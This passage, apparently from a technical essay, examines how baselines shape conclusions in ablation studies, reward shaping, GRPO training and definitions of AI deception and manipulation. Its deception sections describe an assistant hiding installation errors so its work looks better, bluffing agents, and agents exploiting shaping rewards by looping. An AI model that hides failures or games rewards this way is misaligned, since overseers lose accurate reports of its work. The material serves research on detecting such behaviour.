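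The method has limits, some of which Li and Janson acknowledge. Every value a part can take may tell the model something, so even the best constant can cause some spoofing. No formula gives that constant, so they start from the mean and improve it iteratively with gradients, which takes extra computation and may not find the best value.

Another limit is that the constant depends on the prompts used to choose it. Suppose a part only signals that a prompt is about arithmetic. If a researcher chooses the constant using arithmetic prompts alone, the constant can preserve that signal and make the part look unimportant. Mean ablation has the same weakness if the average comes from arithmetic prompts.

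### Claims about locating a dangerous behaviour

Suppose a developer zeroes the outputs of twenty attention heads, and the model stops giving instructions for making a weapon. Those heads may have contained the dangerous knowledge, or zeroing them may have disrupted the model so much that it can't give complicated instructions of any kind. To tell these apart, the developer could ablate twenty random heads, test the model on harmless tasks, and repeat the experiment with a substitute other than zero.

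Li and Subramani's results suggest that heads and blocks will often fail such a test of specificity. They warn that editing particular weights to change one fact may affect other behaviours that use the same weights. They think their results apply less directly to safety methods that adjust a direction in the model's activations instead of a whole part. The choice of method also affects which circuit is found. On average, the circuits their two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits one method found for two different tasks.

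Removing only what a behaviour's examples have in common may also fail to remove the behaviour. In one test, Li and Subramani divided a model's activations into features, patterns that another network had learned to pick out. On prompts like the one about Mary and John, they ablated the 256 features that appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts, and the model still got every answer right. When they ablated the most important features for each prompt separately, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They infer that the common features represented the sentence template, while the features that selected the name varied from prompt to prompt. A developer who ablated only the features common to dangerous requests could likewise leave the model able to answer them.

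A small effect from ablation does not prove that a part is unimportant. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that when researchers disable important attention heads, backup heads can perform their function instead.

The right substitute depends on what the developer claims. If the developer plans to release the model with those twenty heads set to zero, zero ablation is the correct test of whether the model still gives the instructions, because it reproduces the model that people will use. If the developer plans to leave the heads running and monitor them for signs of dangerous requests, the developer is claiming that the heads carry the relevant information. Counterfactual or optimal ablation tests that claim better, because the model could fail under zero ablation only because it was never trained with zeros there.

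## Reward shaping and credit: when the baseline cancels out

A new baseline often changed the conclusion in the cases so far, but in reward design it often provably doesn't. Designers who train an agent by reinforcement learning commonly measure its reward against a baseline, such as the value of the state it just left or the average score of its other attempts. Subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change which option is best. If the amount depends on what the agent does, the best option may change.

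### Rewards for progress

Reward shaping means adding rewards for progress, so that an agent doesn't have to find a distant goal by luck. Klassen (2016) shows in slides how this can go badly wrong, using the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle does better by going back and forth forever than by arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

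Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids it. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state looks, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

*F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

where γ is the discount factor. The baseline is the potential of the state the agent just left. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal and there is no discounting, moving back costs the 3 points that moving forward earned. The loop now loses 2 points.

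To see why this works in general, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of N moves, discounting each by its time step:

*(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)*

When the shaping rewards are summed, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. Shaping then subtracts Φ(s₀) from every policy's total reward, so the full ranking of policies stays the same, not just which one is best.

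Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, can make the agent learn a worse policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Shaping still affects how an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of future reward. A good potential therefore helps the agent learn faster, as better initial estimates would.

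### A potential left over at the end

Most training episodes do end, and then γᴺΦ(s_N) remains. It depends on where the agent finished, so it can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states that the agent can reach in one move from a state with potential 0:

| Final state | Task reward | Potential | Reward with shaping | With γ = 0.9 |
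|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ | 900 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ | 109 |

The second state is better, but with shaping the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward for the last move, but that doesn't work, because the same gap in potential could occur one move earlier. His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, which cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. If episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the potential is set to zero in whatever state the agent is in at that point, even if that state keeps its usual potential in other episodes.

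The guarantee also needs care if the potential depends on the action as well as the state. Shaping then shifts the value of each action by a different amount, and *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent has to add those amounts back before it ranks its actions. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later work showed that a 2015 method for turning any extra reward into a potential-based one can change the best policy. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt the shaping signal during training, and considers it unresolved how fast the signal can change before learning becomes unstable.

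### Credit within a team

When several agents share one reward, none of them can easily tell how much it contributed. A difference reward compares the team's result with what it would have been if agent i had done something else:

*Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by cᵢ)*

G is the team's reward, z is what all the agents did, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, which is often to do nothing. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so it subtracts the same amount whichever action that agent takes. An action by agent i that raises Dᵢ therefore also raises G, whatever the default.

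The default can change how agents compare. Suppose robot A delivers 5 parcels and robot B delivers 3. If the default is to stay idle, A gets 5 points of credit and B gets 3. If the default is a standard route, on which A would have delivered 4 parcels and B only 1, then A gets 1 point and B gets 2, which makes B look more valuable. Yet if A could have delivered a sixth parcel, it would have earned one more point under either default, so A would learn the same behaviour.

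Suppose two drones fly to a fire, and either carries enough water to put it out. The team gets 1 point if the fire goes out. If the baseline for each drone is its own absence, each gets 1 − 1 = 0, because the other would have succeeded alone. The Shapley value gives each drone ½, because it averages over the two orders in which they could join the team, and the first to join adds 1 while the second adds 0.

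Two zeros are hard to accept as an account of who put out the fire. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which divides credit among one agent's successive actions, lists properties that credit should have, including that the credits add up to the whole difference between the actual and baseline outcomes. The drones' Shapley shares have this property, but their difference rewards don't.

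As a training signal, though, zero is the better answer. Suppose each flight costs the team 0.2 points and drone B is flying anyway:

| What drone A does | Team's reward | A's difference reward | A's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Stays away | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With the difference reward, A learns to stay away, which is better for the team. With the Shapley share, A keeps making a flight that nobody needs, because the share gives half its weight to a case in which B is absent. (If both drones learned to stay away at the same time, each would then earn 0.8 by flying, so one of them would have a reason to return.)

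Choosing a default action can be hard because some tasks have no natural way to do nothing. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes an alternative, aristocrat utility, which compares the result of the agent's action with the average result of the actions it might have taken under its current policy. COMA, a well-known method, uses the same idea but predicts the results with a neural network, which avoids extra simulations. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead draws the default at random from the agent's past actions.

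*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies difference rewards to teams of language models. It removes one model, keeps the others fixed and measures how the joint score changes. It requires that the comparison not depend on what the removed model did in that run, which is the condition for the baseline to cancel out.

That condition is harder to meet over many steps. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), the simulator replays each step without one agent's firefighting. The learning algorithm adds up the differences between the actual and replayed outcomes over time, so an agent also gets credit for moving towards a fire it later fights. But the agent's earlier moves help determine the state each replay starts from, so they can affect the baseline. In principle, an agent might get more reward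 by letting a fire grow before fighting it.

### Baselines in policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient methods train an agent by letting it act and then making well-rewarded actions more likely. After the agent takes action a and receives reward r, its parameters θ change in proportion to

*(r − b) · ∇ log π(a)*

Here π(a) is the probability of the action, ∇ log π(a) is the direction that makes it more likely, and b is the baseline. An action that scores above b becomes more likely and one that scores below b becomes less likely. It may seem that b must affect what the agent learns, but its average effect is zero:

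*Σₐ π(a) · b · ∇ log π(a) = b · Σₐ ∇π(a) = b · ∇(1) = 0*

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one lowers others, and the baseline b's contributions to the update cancel on average. This holds for any b that doesn't depend on the action taken. Designers usually subtract a baseline to make the updates less noisy.

However, an agent learns from the actions it happens to sample, not from the average over all of them. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed how much this matters using three levers that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. At first the agent pulled the worst lever about 88% of the time and the best one less than 1% of the time. They calculated the baseline that gives the least noisy updates, then shifted it up or down by ½. Both shifts make the updates equally noisy, but all 15 runs with the higher baseline ended on the best lever, while some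 with the lower baseline settled on the lever that pays 0.7.

The reason is the sign of r − b. If b is 0.2, pulling the 0.7 lever gives +0.5, so the agent pulls it more often, gets more such rewards and may never discover the better lever. If b is 0.8, the same pull gives −0.1 and the agent moves on. Chung and colleagues call the first kind of learning committal and the second non-committal. They proved that the least noisy baseline can leave an agent stuck on a worse lever in this problem, while any baseline between the two highest payoffs leads it to the best lever with certainty. (A designer who knew those payoffs would not need to train the agent, so this is a result about why baselines matter more than a recipe.)

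The same thing happened in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With a baseline 1 point below the one that minimizes noise, the agent got stuck and reached no goal. With higher baselines, the agent earned more but still did not fully settle on the best route. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later reached a similar conclusion for the most common baseline, the agent's expected reward. In the setting it studied, that baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, and the noise is unbounded with or without it.

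Chung and colleagues also proved that an agent that keeps trying every action often enough will find the best one with any bounded baseline. The baseline cancels out on average, but a poor choice can determine what an agent learns if it stops exploring early.

### Comparing a language model's answers with each other

Many developers train language models to reason with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after the company DeepSeek used it for its R1 models. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and a checker scores them. Each answer's advantage, which takes the place of r − b, is

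*Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores*

The baseline is the group's average, so training reinforces an answer that scores 0.6 when the group averages 0.4 and discourages it when the group averages 0.8. The answer is equally good in both groups, but the model usually does better in the second.

The group average includes the answer's own score, so it isn't quite independent of that answer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows why this is harmless. Subtracting the average of all G scores gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the average of the other scores, which is independent of the answer. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right one gets 0.75 instead of 1 and each wrong one gets −0.25 instead of −0.33. All the updates shrink by a quarter, which a higher learning rate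 offsets.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time. If a group of eight answers contains a right one, the group's average reward is at least 0.125, so the right answer's advantage is at most 0.875 before any division. Measured against the model's true success rate, it would be 0.95. Wrong answers to easy questions likewise get too small a penalty.

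But Yang and colleagues are describing only groups with mixed results, and they agree that the average is unbiased over all groups. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong produce no update, so leaving them out of the calculation doesn't change the overall direction of training. Yang and colleagues' remedy gives hard questions more weight and easy ones less, and it improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement may mean the extra weight is useful, not that the baseline was wrong.

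The baseline stops cancelling out when answers affect each other's scores, for instance if a developer adds a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. Each answer then influences the average it is compared with. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that, with such a bonus, the mix of answers that training settles on depends on group size. Dividing by the standard deviation moved that mix by up to 0.19 in probability, and trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the prediction.

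A single extreme score can also distort the comparison. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) warns of this when scores come from another model instead of a right-or-wrong check. If four answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and, by mistake, 8.5, the average is 2.5, so training discourages the answer that scored 0.6. Without the outlier, that answer would have been the best in the group.

### Dividing by length and spread

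The better-established biases in GRPO come from two divisions, not from the choice of baseline. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified both in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

GRPO spreads each answer's advantage evenly over its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalized 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000, so the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. It has the opposite incentive for right answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the growth in answer length that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias and traced much of it to training on wrong answers. The effect can be small. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to a sample of 100 school mathematics questions averaged 281 tokens for the reference model and 295 after further GRPO training, while right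 answers stayed at 212.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. With right-or-wrong scores, the standard deviation is largest when half the answers are right and small when nearly all are right or nearly all are wrong, so the division gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that, with large groups, the model is then trained to maximise the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over questions, where p is the success rate on each question, instead of the average of p itself.

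Both quantities rise with p, so for any one question the best policy is the same. They can rank updates differently when an update raises the success rate on one question and lowers it on another. Suppose an update would raise a model's success rate on a hard question from 5% to 8% and lower it on a second question from 50% to 45%. Average accuracy falls by one percentage point. On the arcsine scale, the hard question gains 0.12 and the other loses 0.10, so the update counts as an improvement.

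Bay and Yearick estimated the effect using 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. The division raised the share of training weight on the easiest and hardest problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". This change stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, recommends Dr. GRPO when easy questions dominate the updates or when answers get longer without getting more accurate.

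Researchers disagree about whether the second division is a fault. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that it usefully adapts the step size to each question. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled. *DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO is biased too, because it still weights questions by p(1 − p) and so favours those of medium difficulty. According to Bay and Yearick, that weighting follows from maximising raw accuracy. Whether either weighting is a bias depends on how much each question should count.

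### When a small bonus takes over

The division can also make reward shaping unsafe. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based game. The agents earned 10 points for success. They also got a shaping reward for predicting what they would see next, which could change an episode's total by at most 0.1.

Early in training, every attempt in a group often fails, and then even a bonus that small accounts for much of the difference between attempts. If two failed attempts earn bonuses of 0.02 and 0.04, the average is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so their advantages are −1 and +1. Making the bonus ten times smaller doesn't change these advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem with rewards for length, where a wrong answer can be reinforced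 just for being shorter than other wrong answers.

Wang's eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the division all collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents ended up predicting their surroundings almost perfectly, but their final success rate was 1% or less whether the bonus had a weight of 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. When Wang removed only the division, the agents did about as well as those that never had a bonus.

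The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell did not strictly cover this bonus even without the division. The potential measured the accuracy of the agent's own predictions, so it depended on the policy as well as the state, and it was not zero at the end of an episode. But the runs without the division broke the same two conditions and did not collapse.

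## Definitions of deception: misled compared with what

A seller knows that a car is faulty, but the buyer is 80% confident that it is sound. The seller mentions, truthfully, that the brakes have been noisy, and the buyer's confidence falls to 60%. Full disclosure would have lowered it to 5%. The remark was informative compared with silence but misleading compared with full disclosure.

The table also includes a case of outright lying. Each score is the buyer's confidence minus what it would have been under the baseline, so a positive score means the buyer was misled.

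| What the seller does | Buyer's confidence | Compared with silence | Compared with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the car is sound | 0.95 | +0.15 | +0.90 |
| Says nothing | 0.80 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Mentions the brakes | 0.60 | −0.20 | +0.55 |
| Discloses everything | 0.05 | −0.75 | 0 |

Switching baselines adds 0.75 to every score, so both baselines rank the seller's options in the same order. As in reward design, the choice of baseline doesn't affect which option leaves the buyer best informed. It can still change whether the seller counts as having deceived the buyer, because that depends on whether the score is above zero.

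Published definitions use both baselines. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, suggests as a first attempt that a signal is deceptive if it lowers the probability the listener gives to the truth. The remark about the brakes raises the buyer's probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.4, so it is not deceptive by this definition. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a message deceptive if another message the speaker could have sent would have brought the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. The remark is deceptive by that definition, although Sobel would not call it a lie, because the seller believes it.

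Sobel's definition depends on which messages the speaker could have sent. A seller with room for only one line in an advertisement, for example, may be unable to disclose everything. In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) point out that such limits make some omissions inevitable.

The listener's earlier belief can also differ from what the listener would have believed if the speaker had said nothing. Suppose the buyer is about to call a mechanic, who would find the fault, and the seller talks the buyer out of it. The buyer's confidence stays at 80%, so a before-and-after comparison shows no deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* describes a test that does detect it. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan hold that a speaker can deceive people by causing them to keep a false belief they would otherwise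 have given up. The two comparisons differ in the same way as the starting-state and inaction baselines for side effects.

### Intention and the reference policy

Neither of these tests asks what the speaker was trying to do. Ward and colleagues include intention in a definition for causal games, which are causal models with decisions and payoffs for several agents. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, a speaker deceives a target about a claim if:

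1. the speaker intentionally causes the target's decision,
2. the target believes the claim and it is false, and
3. the speaker does not believe it.

An agent counts as believing a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would act differently if it had observed that the claim is false. This definition lets researchers test for beliefs without looking inside the agent.

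The reference policy enters through intention. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, compare an agent's policy π with a set of policies that it could have followed instead. The agent intends an outcome if some policy π̂ in that set would have served it at least as well, had the outcome been guaranteed:

*E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π]*

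Here U is the agent's utility. To exclude side effects, the definition requires that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances satisfy the inequality. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were guaranteed, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

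Sahbane and colleagues illustrate deception with a war game. An army is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time, and it can defend or retreat. An opponent sees only that choice and attacks if the army retreats. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack. It also gets 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. Its best policy is always to defend, which is a bluff when it is weak. This policy earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points on average.

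The honest policy of retreating when weak earns 2.8, because the opponent then attacks. If the opponent were guaranteed not to attack a weak army, the honest policy would earn 3. That is more than the 2.9 earned by bluffing, so the bluffing army intends to prevent the attack. The opponent also falsely believes that the army is strong, and the army knows it is weak, so the bluff is deceptive.

But if the only reference policy is to retreat when strong and defend when weak, a weak army avoids attack under either policy, so guaranteeing that outcome makes no difference. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy. Compared with this reference policy, the bluff is unintended and therefore not deceptive.

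The conclusion also reverses in the car example. Suppose the buyer will buy if more than 50% confident, and the seller cares only about the sale. The buyer buys whether the seller stays silent or makes the remark about the brakes, so compared with silence, the seller did not intentionally cause the sale. Full disclosure would have prevented the sale, but if the sale were guaranteed, disclosure would suit the seller just as well. So compared with disclosure, the seller did intend the sale and deceived the buyer.

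One suitable alternative in the reference set is enough to establish intention, so adding policies to the set can make an act count as deceptive but can't make a deceptive act stop counting as one. A developer who wants to detect deception should at least include an honest policy in the set.

Sahbane and colleagues also use the definition in training. Their algorithm, called shielding, starts with a policy known to be safe and rejects any new policy that is deceptive compared with it. When the algorithm finds a better policy that passes, that policy becomes the new reference. In both of their test games, the algorithm learned the best honest policy. But if it ever accepted a policy that bluffs, later policies with the same bluff would pass too, because the reference policy would produce the same outcome.

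In a behavioural test, the experimenter doesn't have to choose a reference set. They guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent changes what it does. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended to get the user an ambulance.

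The experimenter still has to find a way to guarantee the outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues describe a user who asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. A more likely explanation is that the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

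### Looking better than the truth

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) define a kind of deception without referring to intention. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, in cases where those people see only part of that behaviour.

Let G be the true value of what the model did and G_obs the value that a person would estimate from what they saw. The person's overestimate and underestimate are

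*E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)* and *E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)*

For a policy π, Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the averages of these errors, J is the average true value, and J_obs is the average estimated value. Compared with a reference policy π_ref, the policy shows deceptive inflation if

*Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref)* and *J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)*

In other words, people overestimate it more, and it looks better to them. The policy shows overjustification if

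*Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref)* and *J(π) < J(π_ref)*

This means it reduces underestimation but does a worse job. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

Their reference is the truly best policy. They prove that if the person's observations involve no chance, and training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, then that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because J_obs − J always equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. The trained policy looks better than the reference but is worse, so its J_obs − J is larger, and either its overestimate Ē⁺ must be larger or its underestimate Ē⁻ smaller.

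In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install a second program, but the second installation fails half the time. The user sees only a log, and the assistant can hide error messages from it. When the second program doesn't appear in the log, the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 50% chance that it never tried. The table shows the results when the assistant loses 1 extra point for hiding a failure.

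| Policy | True value | Apparent value | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs both, shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Installs both, hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the drivers, so the second program always fails, and hides the error | −6 | −3 | 3 |

Training would pick the second policy because it looks best. Although the assistant hides the same errors in both comparisons, this policy shows deceptive inflation only when compared with the first policy, which is actually the best. It doesn't when compared with the third, because its average overestimate is smaller than the third's.

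The proof works for any reference policy that looks worse than the trained policy but is actually better. The third policy doesn't meet this condition because it is actually worse. Nobody would deliberately choose it as a standard of honesty, but a developer who compares each new model with the previous one could make a similar mistake if the old model hid more failures.

Requiring zero overestimation would avoid the need for a reference policy, but it would be too strict. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the best available action looks even better than it is, so the agent could meet the requirement only by choosing a worse action.

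### The listener's choices and beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by its effect on the listener. In their 2024 paper, they define it as regret, the reward the listener would have received by acting on their earlier beliefs minus the reward after hearing the speaker. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, so that the listener would have done better without the conversation. (The printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which would make helpful speakers deceptive, but the text is clear.)

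The reward can measure either the listener's choices or the accuracy of their beliefs. Suppose the faulty car is worth $3,000 less than its price. The buyer would buy it with or without the remark about the brakes, so regret is zero if the reward measures choices. If it measures beliefs, regret is negative because the remark made the buyer's beliefs more accurate. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) instead compares a victim's decision with that of an agent that can see through the bluff. Such a buyer would refuse the car, so the regret by this measure is $3,000.

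Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate conversations for deceptiveness on a five-point scale. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with those ratings.

| Scenario | Regret from choices | Regret from beliefs | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

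Measures based on beliefs matched people's judgements better than measures based on choices. The combined measure did best, but it was built using regression, which gave it an advantage.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), compared five measures of deception on conversations between language models. It used one model to judge the speaker's remarks and another to estimate the listener's beliefs. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations.

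| Measure | What it records | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of remarks judged deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deception rating | Average deceptiveness of remarks, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | Share of remarks judged false | 0.61 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the changes in belief, in any direction | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | Change in distance from the truth | 0.79 |

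With only 60 conversations, the gap between the last two could be chance. But they can disagree sharply. In one conversation, an honest seller corrected two of a buyer's false beliefs about a house. Belief misalignment was −0.67, meaning that the buyer's beliefs had become more accurate. Deceptive regret was 2, near the top of its usual range of 0 to 2.5, because it treats a correction like a deception. (Despite its name, this measure is not the regret defined in the 2024 paper.)

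Belief misalignment is zero when a conversation leaves the listener as far from the truth as before. This point is hard to see in the published scores because they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores for the house task generally ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a conversation that changed nothing would score 0.67. The eight models averaged about 0.42 on this task without instructions to deceive, which Abdulhai and colleagues treat as substantial deception. Under linear rescaling, a score of 0.42 would mean that buyers ended up closer to the truth on average. The same would be true even if zero were rescaled to 0.5.

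The same problem affects their main training result. A model trained to reduce belief misalignment scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-trained model. They report this as a 77.6% reduction in deception. If 0.67 means no change, neither model misled buyers on average, and the first improved buyers' beliefs about three times as much as the second. The training may still have worked well, but the percentage depends on which score counts as no deception.

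### Silence and omission

If the seller says nothing, the buyer keeps a false belief that the seller could have corrected. Chisholm and Feehan count this as deception by omission, so on their view an adult who doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus is deceiving the child. They think people can also deceive by letting others acquire a false belief, lose a true one or remain ignorant.

The traditional definition is narrower. It says that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This excludes the silent seller, who did not cause the buyer's belief. Some philosophers, including Mahon, also object to counting ignorance as deception. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. If the buyer had never thought about the brakes, the seller's silence would leave the buyer ignorant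 about them rather than mistaken. But this objection does not fully clear the seller, because the buyer falsely believes that the car is sound.

Silence can also cause a false belief. If sellers normally disclose serious faults, a buyer may take silence as evidence that there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that people can deceive by remaining silent, and Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that silence may even be a lie where people would understand it as a statement. In such cases, silence is a poor baseline for judging whether a remark misleads, because silence misleads too.

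Before-and-after measures miss omissions that leave a false belief in place. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example of an omission that belief misalignment detects, in which a charity worker never tells a donor that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and lacks a team of committed staff. The deception count was 0 because none of the worker's remarks was judged deceptive, but belief misalignment was 0.25.

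But the donor already held both of those false beliefs before the conversation, so they added nothing to the score. The 0.25 came from two other beliefs that changed at the end. One was that the charity had no plans for a community kitchen, but the worker had discussed the kitchen throughout, so this was probably an error by the model estimating the donor's beliefs. Without those two changes, belief misalignment would have been 0 as well. A comparison with full disclosure would have detected the omission.

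### Control conditions in recent evaluations

Evaluations of language models often use the model's own behaviour as the comparison. In *WOLF* (2025), models play Werewolf, a game in which some players must hide their identity. After each statement, the speaker rates its own honesty and the other players rate how honest it seemed. The two ratings measure deception and its detection separately, but a model that lies to the other players might also lie when rating itself.

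*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) asks a model a simple question to find out what it believes, then a related but more complex one. If the model gets the simple question right but contradicts that answer on the complex one, the test counts this as deceptive behaviour. The paper acknowledges that the model may instead have found the complex question too hard and guessed. The simple question is therefore a good baseline for belief only if the model could have answered both questions.

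Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) vary the instructions instead. Their sellers get a default prompt, or one telling them to be honest, to lie, or to succeed at all costs. The honest prompt did not reliably produce honest sellers, though it seems the natural control. In the house task, Google's Gemma scored 0.33 for belief misalignment with the honest prompt and 0.48 with the default. Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.75 with the honest prompt and 0.67 with the default, though the paper labels the first Llama 3 and the second Llama 3.1, so they may be different versions. Compared with the honest prompt, the default prompt made Gemma look more deceptive and Llama look less deceptive.

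## Definitions of manipulation: how people would have changed anyway

An AI system can change what people want as well as what they believe. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation and finds that definitions of manipulation draw on four ideas: whether the system had an incentive to change people, whether it pursued that incentive systematically, whether people were unaware of the influence, and whether the influence harmed them. People's preferences also change without AI, so before asking these questions about a particular change, we need to know whether the system caused it.

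Suppose a voter's support for a new tax is 0.50 in January, on a scale from 0 to 1. She reads the news through a personalised recommender, and by June her support is 0.65. It would have reached 0.60 if she had used no feed, and 0.70 if her feed had shown the same sources in chronological order.

| Baseline | Support under the baseline | Effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Her view in January | 0.50 | +0.15 |
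| No feed | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Chronological feed | 0.70 | −0.05 |

Depending on the baseline, the recommender raised her support, raised it slightly, or lowered it. The January baseline treats everything that has happened since January as the system's effect, the same fault that made an agent take the sushi off the belt. Carroll and colleagues also point out that many changes are good for people, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. The other two baselines both describe a world without the recommender. A random feed or a competitor's feed could also represent that world.

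### Estimating natural shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to make this comparison before a company deploys a new recommender:

1. Train a neural network on records of what users saw and what they chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice.
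2. Simulate the same users with the new recommender. Each simulated choice becomes part of the user's history, so the network can estimate how their preferences would develop.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", which are changes in preference that the designers are willing to trust.

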